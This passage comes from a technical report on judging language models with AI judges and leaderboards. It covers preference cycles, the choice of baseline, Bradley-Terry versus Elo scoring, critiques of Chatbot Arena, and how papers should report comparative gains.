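Comparing every pair of models helped less in other experiments, such as the one by Gao and colleagues. In the experiments by Don-Yehiya and colleagues, once there were about 150 prompts, the rankings from the weakest judge, Qwen3 8B, agreed better with human rankings when models were compared with an average single baseline than when every pair was compared.

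### Do the cycles average out?

Don-Yehiya and colleagues accept that judges give contradictory verdicts on single prompts, but argue that the contradictions largely cancel out over hundreds of verdicts, leaving a usable ranking. GPT-4 Turbo's overall win rates contain no cycles, which supports this argument.

*Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (Gupta and Kumar, 2026) also found cycles, in which a judge prefers summary A to B, B to C, and C to A. Four judges compared eight systems' summaries of 30 news documents. When they judged coherence, between 0.8% and 4.1% of all trios of summaries were cycles. Depending on the judge and the criterion, between a third and two thirds of documents had at least one cycle. The share of documents is much higher because each document's eight summaries form 56 trios, any of which can be a cycle.

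Gupta and Kumar then removed the cycles by reversing as few verdicts as possible. Compared with a ranking by plain win rate, the repaired ranking agreed better with human scores for one judge, worse for another and equally well for two. Each difference was one pair of systems out of 28. Mistral Small, the judge with the most cycles, also agreed least with the human ranking (tau of .071, compared with at least .571 for the other three), but removing its cycles did not change its tau.

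Other studies report much higher rates, partly because they count differently. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a dataset of preferences between long answers to questions, gives violation rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5. It leaves out trios in which one answer wins both of its comparisons, which raises the rate because those trios can't form a cycle.

*ELSPR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that, with Qwen2.5-Max as the judge, 68% of answers to AlpacaEval's prompts belong to a group connected by a loop of preferences, counting a tie as a preference in both directions. If a judge ranks seven answers consistently, except that it prefers the worst to the best, that one verdict connects all seven in a loop and produces a score of 100%, although only five of the 35 trios contain a cycle.

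Yu and colleagues also tried to make a judge more consistent by removing from its training data the verdicts that created loops, about a fifth of the total. Their measure of intransitivity fell from 64.3% to 50.5%, but agreement with human evaluators rose by only 0.6 percentage points. Most of the contradictions that disappeared had apparently done little harm to the judge's accuracy.

The averaging argument works for contradictions that resemble random noise, but not when systems have different strengths, as in the example with coding, writing and factual prompts. In that example, the judge was consistent on every prompt, and averaging produced the cycle. An evaluator therefore can't rule out a misleading baseline by showing that the judge rarely contradicts itself.

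### Two-point gains on a leaderboard

The choice of baseline matters most for models close in ability, which alignment researchers usually compare. In *The Progress Illusion*, Xu, Gaur and colleagues tested whether automatic benchmarks can rank such models correctly.

Developers usually validate a benchmark by its correlation with Chatbot Arena over a wide range of models. This test is easy to pass, because many pairs consist of a strong model and a weak one. Xu, Gaur and colleagues recalculated Kendall's tau using only pairs whose benchmark scores differed by less than a chosen margin. These are some of the results:

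| Benchmark | All pairs | Within 10 points | Within 5 points | Within 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | .869 | .730 | .517 | .196 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, raw | .815 | .763 | .616 | .319 |
| Arena-Hard | .773 | .470 | .325 | .207 |
| MixEval | .808 | .633 | .333 | .384 |

Ignoring ties, a tau of .869 means that the benchmark orders about 93% of model pairs as people do, and a tau of .196 means about 60%. The researchers estimate that recent papers typically report improvements of two points on these benchmarks. A two-point lead in length-controlled win rate therefore predicts which model people would prefer only slightly better than a coin toss. Length control improves the overall ranking, but for close pairs it gave worse results than the raw win rate.

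Some decline is inevitable for pairs with nearly equal scores, because the benchmark's ranking is least certain there and the human ranking may be uncertain too. To address the human uncertainty, Gao and colleagues kept only pairs whose confidence intervals on Chatbot Arena did not overlap. With GPT-4o as judge on AlpacaEval's prompts, tau still fell by about .25 for pairs within roughly 40 Arena points (a 56% win rate).

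The baseline can't be the only cause either, because the correlation also fell for MixEval, which combines existing test questions and doesn't compare answers with a baseline. Xu, Gaur and colleagues had to vary the baseline to isolate its effect.

### Human votes through a single baseline

They first did this without a language-model judge. Chatbot Arena had released 55,000 human votes on 64 models. The official ranking uses votes between all kinds of pairs, so the researchers built alternative rankings that used only the votes involving one chosen model, as if it were a benchmark's baseline. They repeated this for the ten models with the most votes, including these:

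| Baseline | Votes | Tau with the official ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Instant 1 | 4,136 | .583 |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 6,165 | .575 |
| Vicuna-33B | 3,720 | .547 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7,083 | .470 |
| Claude 2.1 | 5,583 | .433 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, November 2023 preview | 7,387 | .399 |

The worst baseline was GPT-4 Turbo, which AlpacaEval 2.0 uses. It also had the most votes, so a lack of data doesn't explain why it ranked last.

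A shortage of data probably explains part of the low overall agreement. Even GPT-4 Turbo has little more than 100 votes per opponent across 63 opponents, which leaves a random error of up to about 5 points in each win rate. Arena users also write their own prompts, so different opponents faced different questions, a problem that a benchmark with fixed prompts avoids. The tau values therefore shouldn't be read as estimates of AlpacaEval's accuracy, but the differences between them show that the choice of baseline matters even when people are the judges.

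### Does a baseline work best near its own level?

Xu, Gaur and colleagues divided the models into four tiers by their human scores. Within each tier, they measured the average number of places between a model's rank under a given baseline and its rank in the human results. For example, if a baseline swapped the top two of four models, the average would be half a place.

When humans judged the comparisons, baselines were generally better at ranking models in tiers near their own. GPT-4 Turbo was the best of the ten baselines at ranking the top tier and among the worst at ranking the lower tiers, as a floor effect would predict.

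The pattern was less clear with a language-model judge. A rerun of AlpacaEval kept its prompts and judge but used 20 baselines and 46 tested models. Each of the first four rows below averages the results for baselines from one tier. The last row gives the range for six mixtures of tiers, in which the evaluator chose a baseline at random for each prompt.

| Baselines | All pairs | Within 10 points | Within 5 points | Within 2 points |
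|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top tier (5 models) | .745 | .424 | .221 | .123 |
| Second tier (4) | .752 | .405 | .172 | −.006 |
| Third tier (8) | .742 | .405 | .217 | .070 |
| Bottom tier (3) | .705 | .411 | .303 | .136 |
| Mixtures of tiers | .672–.717 | .360–.381 | .167–.202 | .045–.080 |

Bottom-tier baselines gave the worst overall ranking, but they did best on pairs of models within five points of each other and within two, and at ordering models within a tier. All four tiers did badly on close pairs, and the differences between tiers are small enough that chance could explain some of them, particularly since the bottom tier has only three models.

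The individual results partly support Don-Yehiya and colleagues' recommendation to use mid-strength baselines. Yi 34B, a second-tier model, produced the best overall ranking, with a tau of .795. ChatGLM2-6B, the weakest of the 20 models, produced the worst, with .673. But Llama 3 70B, from the top tier, reached .771, so a model's tier is only a rough guide to its value as a baseline.

### Several baselines, at triple or equal cost

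WildBench averages the scores from three baselines, and this appeared to help. Xu, Gaur and colleagues compared its average with each baseline used alone, for 21 models:

| WildBench baseline | All pairs | Within 5 points | Within 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | .852 | .100 | −.333 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | .890 | .368 | .000 |
| Llama 2 70B | .852 | .091 | −.429 |
| Average of the three | .900 | .579 | .455 |

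The last column is based on very few pairs, so it only weakly suggests that averaging turned a useless measure into a moderately good one. In the paper's appendix, only 11 pairs of models have scores within two points of each other when averaged across baselines, and eight of those pairs are in the right order. Random guessing would get at least eight right about 11% of the time. Each single baseline has between six and nine pairs that close.

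The evidence for averaging is somewhat better for pairs within five points, where the average of the three baselines ordered 15 of 19 correctly and Haiku alone ordered 13. Over all 210 pairs, the average ordered about one more pair correctly than Haiku did. Adding two baselines to a well-chosen one therefore produced only a small measurable gain, though it did protect against choosing GPT-4 Turbo or Llama 2 70B as the only baseline.

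WildBench's three baselines also tripled the number of judgments. In the AlpacaEval experiment, the mixtures used several baselines but no more judgments than a single baseline would. They did no better than single baselines, either in overall correlation or on close pairs. This suggests that part of WildBench's gain came from the extra judgments, which reduce random error, and not from the variety of its baselines. The two experiments used different prompts and models, so the comparison is not conclusive.

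Gao and colleagues tested how best to allocate a fixed number of judgments. Agreement with the human ranking fell as they used fewer prompts and made more comparisons on each, which favours a single baseline on a large benchmark over a tournament on a small one. But more prompts reduce only random error. If the baseline distorts the ranking because its strengths and weaknesses differ from those of the tested models, the distortion will remain however many similar prompts the evaluator adds. Correcting it requires other opponents or a direct comparison between the methods.

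## What Bradley-Terry and Elo scores repair

Leaderboards that use many opponents usually give each system a strength score instead of a win rate. Evaluators calculate these scores either by fitting the Bradley-Terry model to all the results at once or by adjusting them after every match, as chess federations do with Elo ratings. Both methods put systems on a scale that doesn't flatten at the extremes, the way win rates do near 0% and 100%. They add no information if every match was against the same baseline.

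### Fitting all the results at once

The Bradley-Terry model predicts results from strengths. An evaluator has the results and needs the strengths. *Maximum-likelihood* fitting chooses the strengths that make the observed results most probable. If system $i$ beat system $j$ in $w_{ij}$ matches, the fitted strengths $s$ maximise

$$\sum_{i\neq j} w_{ij}\,\ln\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_i-s_j)}} .$$

Fitting the Bradley-Terry model is a logistic regression, so standard statistical software can do it. The formula depends only on differences in strength, so *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) sets one model's strength to zero and measures the others relative to it.

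At the best fit, every system's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. Suppose that three systems, P, Q and R, play 100 matches per pair:

| Pair | Actual wins for the first system | Wins predicted by the fit |
|---|---|---|
| P against Q | 60 | 62 |
| Q against R | 60 | 62 |
| P against R | 75 | 73 |

P has 135 wins in both columns. No set of strengths matches all three results exactly, because P's 60-to-40 advantage over Q and Q's 60-to-40 advantage over R imply that P beats R 69% of the time, not 75%. As a compromise, the fit puts P ahead of Q by 0.49 and Q ahead of R by the same amount. The 60 wins over Q alone would have given P a lead of 0.41, so P's results against R raised its estimated lead over Q.

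### Updating after every match

Elo's method needs no record of past matches. After A plays B, the new rating is

$$R_A' = R_A + K\,(S_A - E_A),\qquad E_A=\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}} ,$$

where $S_A$ is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a loss, and $E_A$ is the result that the old ratings predicted. B's rating changes by the same amount in the opposite direction. The constant $K$ sets how far one result can move a rating.

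Final Elo ratings depend on the order of the matches. Suppose that A and B start with equal ratings, each wins five of ten matches, and $K$ is 32. A finishes 50 points behind B if its five wins come first, and 50 points ahead if they come last. The Bradley-Terry fit gives A and B equal scores in both cases.

Giving recent matches more weight makes sense for chess players, who improve and decline, but a language model with fixed weights does neither. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* post of December 2023 explains that the team had struggled to find a $K$ that kept scores stable and still let new models rise quickly. The team had settled on averaging scores over 1,000 random orderings of the votes, but this made the confidence intervals too wide. They switched to Bradley-Terry because they had the full history of votes and expected most models to stay the same.

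The average scores and the ranking barely changed, so the switch mainly improved the estimates of uncertainty. The operators also began to rate versions of the same commercial model separately, since the new method assumes that a model doesn't change. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 49 points above the June version, which corresponds to a 57% win rate.

Elo updating without the shuffling can do much worse. Ghosh, Dziadzio and colleagues (2024), in *ONEBENCH to Test Them All*, converted the results of four existing test collections into comparisons between models. They then measured how well three methods recovered each collection's own ranking by average score. The third method, Plackett-Luce, extends Bradley-Terry to rankings of more than two systems. The figures are Kendall's tau:

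| Test collection | Elo updating | Bradley-Terry | Plackett-Luce |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | .35 | .85 | .88 |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | .21 | .97 | .99 |
| VHELM (images and text) | .63 | .69 | .80 |
| LMMs-Eval (images and text) | .33 | .42 | .64 |

Over three runs, the Elo results varied by .02 to .13, while the other two methods gave the same results to two decimal places each time. A better choice of $K$ might have improved the Elo results, but they would still have depended on the order of the matches.

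Many papers still call their scores "Elo" when they come from a Bradley-Terry fit. In that case the word refers only to the scale.

### Converting a win rate to Elo points

On the Elo scale, a win rate of $p$ corresponds to a lead of

$$\text{Elo difference} = 400\,\log_{10}\frac{p}{1-p} .$$

| Win rate | 50% | 55% | 60% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead in Elo points | 0 | 35 | 70 | 191 | 382 | 512 | 798 |

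One unit of strength on the logistic curve equals $400/\ln 10$ Elo points, or about 174. Chatbot Arena also adds 1,000 to every score so that the scores resemble chess ratings. Its operators describe this rescaling as purely cosmetic because it doesn't change any prediction.

Converting win rates to Elo scores stretches the ends of the scale. A rise from 50% to 51% adds 7 Elo points, while a rise from 98% to 99% adds 122. A few mistaken verdicts can therefore change an Elo score substantially when the win rate is near 100%.

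### One baseline, no new information

When every match is against one baseline, fitting the Bradley-Terry model is the same as converting the win rate. Suppose a method wins $w$ of its $N$ comparisons with the baseline. Its strength appears in no other results, and its predicted number of wins must equal its actual number, so

$$N\times\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_{\text{method}}-s_{\text{baseline}})}} = w \quad\Longrightarrow\quad s_{\text{method}}-s_{\text{baseline}}=\ln\frac{w}{N-w} .$$

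The right-hand side is the logarithm of the odds of winning. It rises whenever the win rate rises, so it ranks the methods in the same order. A paper that replaces win rates against GPT-4 Turbo with "Elo scores" calculated from the same verdicts only changes the scale.

Converting win rates to Elo points makes gaps easier to compare across baselines. Suppose again that method A has a 55-to-45 advantage over method B. Against a baseline as strong as B, their win rates are 55% and 50%, and A leads by 35 Elo points. Against a much weaker baseline, their win rates are 91.7% and 90%, which put them 417 and 382 Elo points above the baseline, so A still leads by 35.

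The conversion can't restore the precision that the weak baseline lost. A log-odds estimate from $N$ prompts has a standard error of $1/\sqrt{Np(1-p)}$, which grows as $p$ approaches 0 or 1. If each method answers its own independent set of 805 prompts, the number in AlpacaEval, the results are:

| Baseline | Gap in win rate | Standard error | Gap in Elo points | Standard error | Gap divided by standard error |
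|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As strong as B | 5.0 points | 2.5 | 35 | 17 | 2.0 |
| Much weaker than B | 1.7 points | 1.4 | 35 | 30 | 1.2 |

The last column is the same whether the evaluator works in percentage points or Elo points. With the even baseline, the 95% confidence interval for A's lead runs from about 1 to 69 Elo points, which just excludes a tie. With the weak baseline, it runs from −24 to 94, so the evaluator can't tell which method is better and would need about 2,400 prompts per method to match the even baseline's precision.

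Using the same prompts for both methods usually reduces the error somewhat, because an easy prompt helps both. Comparing A directly with B reduces it further, to a standard error of 12 Elo points on 805 prompts, and takes half as many judgments.

### When a method wins every comparison

A method that beats the baseline on all 805 prompts has an infinite estimated strength, because any finite strength leaves some chance of a loss, so a larger one always fits the results better. A method that loses every comparison has an estimate of minus infinity.

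The same problem can occur with many opponents. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) explains the condition Lester Ford gave in 1957 for finite estimates to exist. For every way of dividing the systems into two groups, each group must have at least one win against the other. With a single baseline, every method must therefore win at least once and lose at least once against it.

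*Regularisation* keeps the estimates finite by penalising large strengths. Arena includes such a penalty in its general formula, partly to ensure a unique solution when there are few votes. Adding imaginary results is simpler and has a similar effect. Adding half a win and half a loss to 805 straight wins gives a lead of 1,283 Elo points, while adding one of each gives a lead of 1,163.

The 120-point difference comes entirely from the evaluator's choice, so neither figure measures the method's strength. The results do show, with 95% confidence, that the method's true win rate is above 99.6%, which puts its lead at about 970 points or more. Two methods that both win every comparison get equal scores with any amount of regularisation, even if one is much better.

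### What varied opponents add

When models face several opponents, Bradley-Terry can correct for some models facing stronger opponents than others. Suppose one model wins 50% of its matches against opponents rated 1,200 and another wins 60% against opponents rated 1,000. The second has the higher win rate, but its rating is only 1,070, compared with 1,200 for the first. Plain win rates on Chatbot Arena would be misleading in this way, because models there meet different opponents.

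If every system meets every other equally often, Bradley-Terry ranks the systems in the same order as their total wins. This is because a stronger system has a higher predicted win rate against every opponent, and the predicted win totals equal the actual ones. Consistent with this, Gao and colleagues found that Bradley-Terry and plain win rates produced mostly the same rankings when the judge simply picked a winner in each pair. They left out Elo updating because its rankings depend on the order in which the results are processed.

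The format of the judge's verdicts affected the rankings more. In almost all tests, five-level verdicts, from much better to much worse, agreed less well with human rankings than a plain choice of winner did. Strong judges did slightly better when they scored each answer separately, while weaker judges did considerably better when they compared pairs.

Using varied opponents also lets an evaluator concentrate judgments on close matches, which are the most informative. Chiang and colleagues designed a sampling rule that favours the pairs for which one more vote would most reduce uncertainty. Once a method easily beats one opponent, the evaluator can compare it with stronger ones and still use the earlier results to estimate its score.

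Uneven numbers of matches can still make ratings less reliable. Michigan Engineering's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) describes a test in which researchers fitted several rating systems to part of two sets of human votes and checked the rankings against the remaining votes. Glicko, a system used in e-sports, gave the most consistent results, especially when some models had many more comparisons than others. Bradley-Terry could be equally accurate only when comparisons were spread evenly across models.

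### What a single strength leaves out

Bradley-Terry and Elo scores have no natural zero. Adding 200 points to every model's score changes no prediction, so a score of 1,400 can be interpreted only relative to another model's score from the same fit. Scores from two separate leaderboards aren't comparable, even if both use the Elo scale.

The ranking can also depend on how often each pair plays. Suppose X beats Z 70% of the time, Y beats Z 65% of the time, and Y beats X 52% of the time. With 100 matches per pair, X has 118 wins and Y has 117, so the fit puts X first. If X and Y play 200 matches while the other pairs still play 100, the same win rates put Y first. The order changes once X and Y play more than 1.25 times as many matches as either other pair.

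If the Bradley-Terry model held exactly, the schedule would affect only the precision of the scores. But real judges' preferences don't fit it exactly and sometimes form cycles, so the fitted strengths are averages over whatever matches took place. Adding a fourth model that Y beats more easily than X does would also move Y up, without any change in X or Y.

Giving each model a single strength score also hides differences between tasks. Arena publishes separate rankings for different kinds of prompt, which helps if the reader knows which kind matters.

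Nor does the basic model allow for style. If A beats the baseline more often than B only because its answers are longer, the fit turns that advantage into strength like any other. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, corrected for this by adding four terms to the regression, for differences in length and in the numbers of headings, lists and bold passages. For length, the term is

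$$\frac{\text{length}_A-\text{length}_B}{\text{length}_A+\text{length}_B} ,$$

so an extra 20 tokens matter much more in a short answer than in a long one. Length had by far the largest effect of the four. With the correction, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. Like AlpacaEval's length control, this regression can't separate useful length from padding, a limitation that the three researchers acknowledge.

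### Do stronger models give more correct answers?

In *Correct Looks Better* (ICML 2026), Remeli and Hardt tested whether Bradley-Terry rankings reflect ability or only appearance. They used five benchmarks whose questions have known answers, including school mathematics and graduate-level science. On each benchmark, they ranked 10 to 27 models by accuracy. Language-model judges then compared the models' answers in pairs, and Remeli and Hardt fitted a Bradley-Terry model to the verdicts to produce a second ranking.

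The two rankings agreed closely, with a Kendall's tau above .79 on all five benchmarks. On four of them, only 6% to 9% of model pairs were in the wrong order.

Comparing answers in pairs helped most when the judge was weak. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, a weak judge's ranking was 38% away from the accuracy ranking when the judge marked each answer right or wrong separately, and 20% away when it compared answers in pairs. If this distance is the share of pairs ranked in the wrong order, 20% corresponds to a tau of .60, so the close agreement does not extend to every judge.

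In about 60% of comparisons, both answers were right or both were wrong, so correctness couldn't decide the winner. Judges then relied on superficial features. Repetitive text, for example, cut the probability of preferring one of the answers from 81% to 29%, but had no such effect when exactly one answer was correct. The comparisons that correctness couldn't decide were still informative, with a tau of .68 compared with about .80 overall.

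These results are good evidence that pairwise verdicts can measure ability on questions with checkable answers. They are much weaker evidence about advice, creative writing or responses to dangerous requests, which alignment researchers often assess with win rates. Prompts for these tasks may have no correct answer, so superficial features could influence a larger share of the verdicts.

### "The Leaderboard Illusion" and Arena's reply

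Singh and colleagues argue that Chatbot Arena's scores were unreliable because of problems that no scoring formula could fix. They examined two million votes on 243 models from January 2024 to April 2025. Several of them work at Cohere, whose models are ranked on the leaderboard.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" mainly criticizes private testing on Chatbot Arena. Developers could enter several unreleased versions of a model under code names, see the scores, and publish only the best. By the paper's count, Meta tested 27 such versions and Google 10 between January and March 2025. Because every score contains random error, the highest of several is likely to have a positive error, so on average it overstates the model's strength. Bradley-Terry fitting cannot correct for the scores that developers leave unpublished.

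The size of the effect is disputed. The paper describes its own simulation inconsistently. A summary gives a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions, while the main text gives about 50 points from testing 20. If scores follow a normal distribution, the first figure requires a standard deviation of about 65 points between versions and the second about 27. Arena replied that the simulation's spread was arbitrary and bore no relation to real scores. Arena estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each, shrinking to zero as new votes arrive.

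Arena's estimate is plausible for versions of equal strength. With 3,000 votes, random error has a standard deviation of roughly 6 points, and the best of 50 scores would be inflated by about 14 points. When versions differ in strength, choosing the best one produces a larger gain, but much of that gain is a real improvement as judged by Arena's voters. Choosing the best version is still unfair if some developers don't know they can do the same.

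Singh and colleagues also tested the effect on Arena itself by entering the same small Cohere model twice. It scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models in between. Arena pointed out that the confidence intervals, each about 20 points either way, overlap. The 17-point gap is ordinary random error, but a developer who publishes only the higher score still benefits from it.

The same problem affects a paper that uses a fixed baseline. Suppose researchers test ten equally good versions of a method on 805 prompts, each with a win rate near 50%, and report only the best result. If the errors are independent, the reported score will be about 19 Elo points too high on average, which is more than half of A's 35-point advantage over B.

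Another complaint is about how old models are retired. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing in matches, though the site's code listed only 47 as retired. Meanwhile, users' prompts had come to include more mathematics, code and languages other than English, but a retired model's score is still based on the old prompts.

In a simulation with four models and two kinds of task, the final ranking changed when one model was retired before the mix of tasks shifted. Two of the three remaining models moved up and the other moved down. The models were invented, so the simulation shows that retiring models can distort a ranking, but not how much it distorted Arena's.

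Singh and colleagues also report that training on Arena data raised a model's win rate by up to 112%. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on three mixtures of data. The model beat Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 23.5% of Arena-Hard's prompts when the mixture had no Arena data, and on 49.9% when it had 70%. Arena objected that the result doesn't measure a gain on the leaderboard, because Arena-Hard uses a language-model judge instead of human votes.

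The 112% figure also depends on the baseline. The odds of winning rose by a factor of 3.2, or about 204 Elo points. Against a weaker baseline that the original model beat half the time, the same Elo gain would have raised the win rate from 50% to 76%, a relative gain of 53%. The improvement was large on either measure, but it was specific to this kind of prompt. Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 66.5% to 65.9%.

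### How Arena calculates its scores now

Arena still uses Bradley-Terry, with several additions. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records most of them, and LMArena, as the company then called itself, published the code as a package named Arena-Rank. The calculation for the main text leaderboard works as follows:

1. **Select the votes.** Only votes cast before the user learns the models' names count. Filters remove repeated prompts, attempts to make a model reveal its identity, and votes from users with anomalous voting patterns.
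2. **Weight them.** Since July 2025, matches that occur often have counted for less and rare ones for more.
3. **Fit the regression.** Besides the models' strengths, it includes the terms for style. In May 2026 Arena added two more terms, because it had begun to count votes from ordinary chats that it converts into comparisons partway through. Users in these chats favoured the answer on the left, and models had an advantage when their own developer's model had written the earlier replies.
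4. **Calculate confidence intervals.** A formula has replaced repeated resampling of the votes and gives nearly identical results.

Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still allows developers to test several versions of a model privately before release. Since September 2025, however, Arena has marked the score of a model tested this way as preliminary until enough new votes arrive after its release. This deals with the random part of the advantage, since new votes don't share the errors of the old ones.

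The policy also states that weighting keeps the scores unbiased, however often each model appears. Weighting does stop the schedule from determining the ranking in cases like that of X, Y and Z. But weighting every pair equally is itself a choice, and in that example it ranks X first even though Y beats X head to head. Weighting also can't supply votes on new prompts for a model that has left the site, and Arena acknowledges that it widens the confidence intervals.

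On 22 November 2026, Arena (2026) listed 427 models on its text leaderboard, based on 9.2 million votes. Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1,527 points, 7 more than Gemini 4 Argon, which corresponds to winning 51% of matches between the two. The tenth-place model had 1,501 points, so the leader would be expected to beat it only 54% of the time. A separate Arena ranking, which does not correct for style, gives each of its top two models a margin of error of 7 points either way. With margins that large, a 7-point lead could easily be due to chance.

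## How to report a comparative gain

Papers that report a gain measured by a language-model judge often omit facts readers need to assess it. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) measures how often this happens and how large a gain must be for a judged benchmark to detect it.

### What papers disclose

Anand collected 628 research papers from 2024 to 2026, drew 320 at random, and had a language model search each one for certain facts. The model had to quote the relevant passage or answer that the paper didn't state the fact. It processed 312 papers successfully, of which 227 used a judge to compare systems:

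| Fact | Papers that give it | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the judge model | 207 | 91.2% |
| Number of prompts | 159 | 70.0% |
| Any measure of uncertainty | 104 | 45.8% |
| Exact version of the judge | 88 | 38.8% |
| Whether the researchers repeated the evaluation | 45 | 19.8% |
| Control of the order of answers | 36 | 15.9% |

The paper's text gives the total as 227, but the heading of its table gives 92. The correct total is 227, because each percentage matches a whole number of papers out of 227, while no whole number out of 92 gives 91.2%. The 92 probably comes from an earlier draw of 120 papers, for which the paper reports rates of 20.7% and 45.7%. Those rates match 19 and 42 papers out of 92.

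The last row, on answer order, probably understates good practice, because order matters only when a judge sees two answers at once, and many of the 227 papers had the judge score one answer at a time. The row on judge versions is also uncertain, because in a check of 30 papers, a human reader found an exact version in 73% and the automated method in 53%. For repetition, the two rates were close, at 16.7% and 20.0%.

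### The smallest gain a benchmark can detect

The *minimum detectable difference* is the smallest difference between two systems that an evaluation can distinguish from noise at a stated confidence level. To estimate it for pairwise judging, Anand compared 12 systems with one baseline, GPT-4o mini, on 24 prompts. Four judges compared each pair of answers twice in each order, giving 4,608 verdicts.

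Two equally good systems can get different win rates because the chosen prompts happen to suit one of them, or because the chosen judge does. For one run with $N$ prompts and $J$ judges, the minimum detectable difference at 95% confidence is

$$\text{MDD}=1.96\sqrt{2\left(\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{prompt}}}{N}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{judge}}}{J}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{rest}}}{NJ}\right)} .$$

Here $\sigma^2_{\text{prompt}}$ is the variance in the systems' relative performance across prompts, $\sigma^2_{\text{judge}}$ is the variance across judges, and $\sigma^2_{\text{rest}}$ is all other variance. Adding prompts doesn't shrink the judge term, because a judge that favors one system's answers will favor them on the new prompts too.

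| Prompts | MDD with one judge | MDD with two judges |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 19.1 points | – |
| 500 (as in Arena-Hard) | 10.1 points | 7.5 points |
| 805 (as in AlpacaEval) | 9.8 points | 7.1 points |
| Unlimited | 9.2 points | 6.5 points |

The last row follows from the formula and the paper's estimate of 0.0011 for $\sigma^2_{\text{judge}}$.

Anand also extracted 53 gains in win rate from the published papers. The median was 7.0 points, and 37 gains (70%) were smaller than the one-judge floor at the benchmarks' usual size. With two judges, 27 (51%) would still fall below the floor. A gain below the floor may be real, but the evaluation is too imprecise to show it.

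The one-judge floor is high because it tests whether a gain would survive a change of judge. If a paper claims only that one judge prefers its method, the judge term drops out, and the same estimates imply a floor of about 3 points at 805 prompts. The median gain of 7 points would clear that. But most readers want to know whether the method is better, not just whether GPT-4 Turbo prefers it. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), 12 of 15 comparisons held up under the main judge, but a second judge overturned four of those 12.

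Anand acknowledges that the 70% figure is rough, because it applies one floor to gains measured on other benchmarks, with other baselines and judges. The estimate of $\sigma^2_{\text{judge}}$ rests on only four judges. It ranges from 0.0003 to 0.0021 depending on the order of the answers and the systems included, so the limit for one judge could be anywhere from 5 to 13 points.

The 12 systems were also very different models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5.4 mini. Alignment papers often compare two versions of the same model. Judges probably disagree less about such pairs, so the floor for them may be lower.

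The 9.8-point floor is lenient in one respect, because a real difference of exactly that size would reach statistical significance only half the time. A real difference must be about 14 points to have an 80% chance of being detected. Since no single floor suits every paper, researchers should calculate the minimum detectable difference for their own evaluation and report it beside the gain.

### Show the answers in both orders

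In the same experiment, a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first than when it came second. If one of two equally good systems were always shown first, a bias of this size would give it a win rate of about 54%, close to the 55-to-45 advantage that many alignment papers report.

Comparing two methods against the same baseline in the same order cancels position bias only if both methods gain equally from coming first. The effect varied between systems, with a standard deviation of 7.3 points and a maximum of 25. Some of this variation is probably noise, since each system answered only 24 prompts.

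No standard correction would work, because the direction of position bias depends on the judge and the task. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o mini favoured the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. In *BayesJudge* (2026), which used news summaries, the same model's verdict depended on the order of the answers for 329 pairs. It consistently chose the second answer on 273 of these and the first on 27. Claude Haiku 4.5 consistently chose the second answer on 794 pairs and the first on one.

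The order of the answers can have a large effect on single verdicts, even with the best judges. *LLMAdBench* (2026) tested eight judges on answers containing advertisements and swapped the order of each pair. On average, 31% of verdicts did not change as they should have, and the rate for the most stable judge was 24%.

The usual way to correct for order effects is to judge each pair twice, once in each order, and count a win only if both verdicts agree. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) does this and records a disagreement as a tie. If the judge itself never calls a tie, and a tie counts as half a win, the win rate equals the average over the two orders. The recorded ties can include both pairs that are truly close and pairs on which the judge's choice depended on the order, so a paper should also state how many verdicts reversed.

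The order in which the two answers are presented should be stated even when it is fixed. The first version of *Pinned and Still Unstable* labelled the tested model's answer as the first. According to a correction, the reference answer had always come first, so position bias would have affected the results in the opposite direction.

### Match the comparison to the claim

A win rate supports a claim only if the baseline is the thing that the claim mentions:

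| Claim | Comparison that tests it |
|---|---|
| Training improved the model | The trained model against its starting model |
| The method is better than existing ones | The new method head to head with the strongest competitor |
| A correction tool improves a product | Answers with the tool against answers without it, on all prompts |
| The model approaches the state of the art | The model against a current leading model |
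| Many models rank in a certain order | Each model against a baseline of middling strength |

Most papers on alignment methods make the second claim, so they need a direct comparison with a competitor. Both methods should start from the same model, use the same data and be tried with the same number of settings, which the paper should report, since poor settings can make any competitor look weak. Gorbatovski and colleagues also averaged each method's three best settings, to check that the ranking did not depend on one lucky setting.

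Training the same method twice can also give different results. Li discovered that a software fault had made training runs with different random seeds identical. After the fault was fixed, accuracy varied between runs of the same method with a standard deviation of up to 2 points. Anand had a similar problem with judges, where the service relaying requests had stored earlier replies, so 99.8% of repeated judgments were word-for-word identical. Both faults would have made the results look perfectly repeatable, so exact agreement between repeated runs is a reason to suspect a fault.

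A typical paper involves three systems: the starting model, a competitor and the new method. It should compare all three pairs, as Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend for groups this small. The reader then learns whether training helped, whether the competitor helped as much, and which of the two methods is better.

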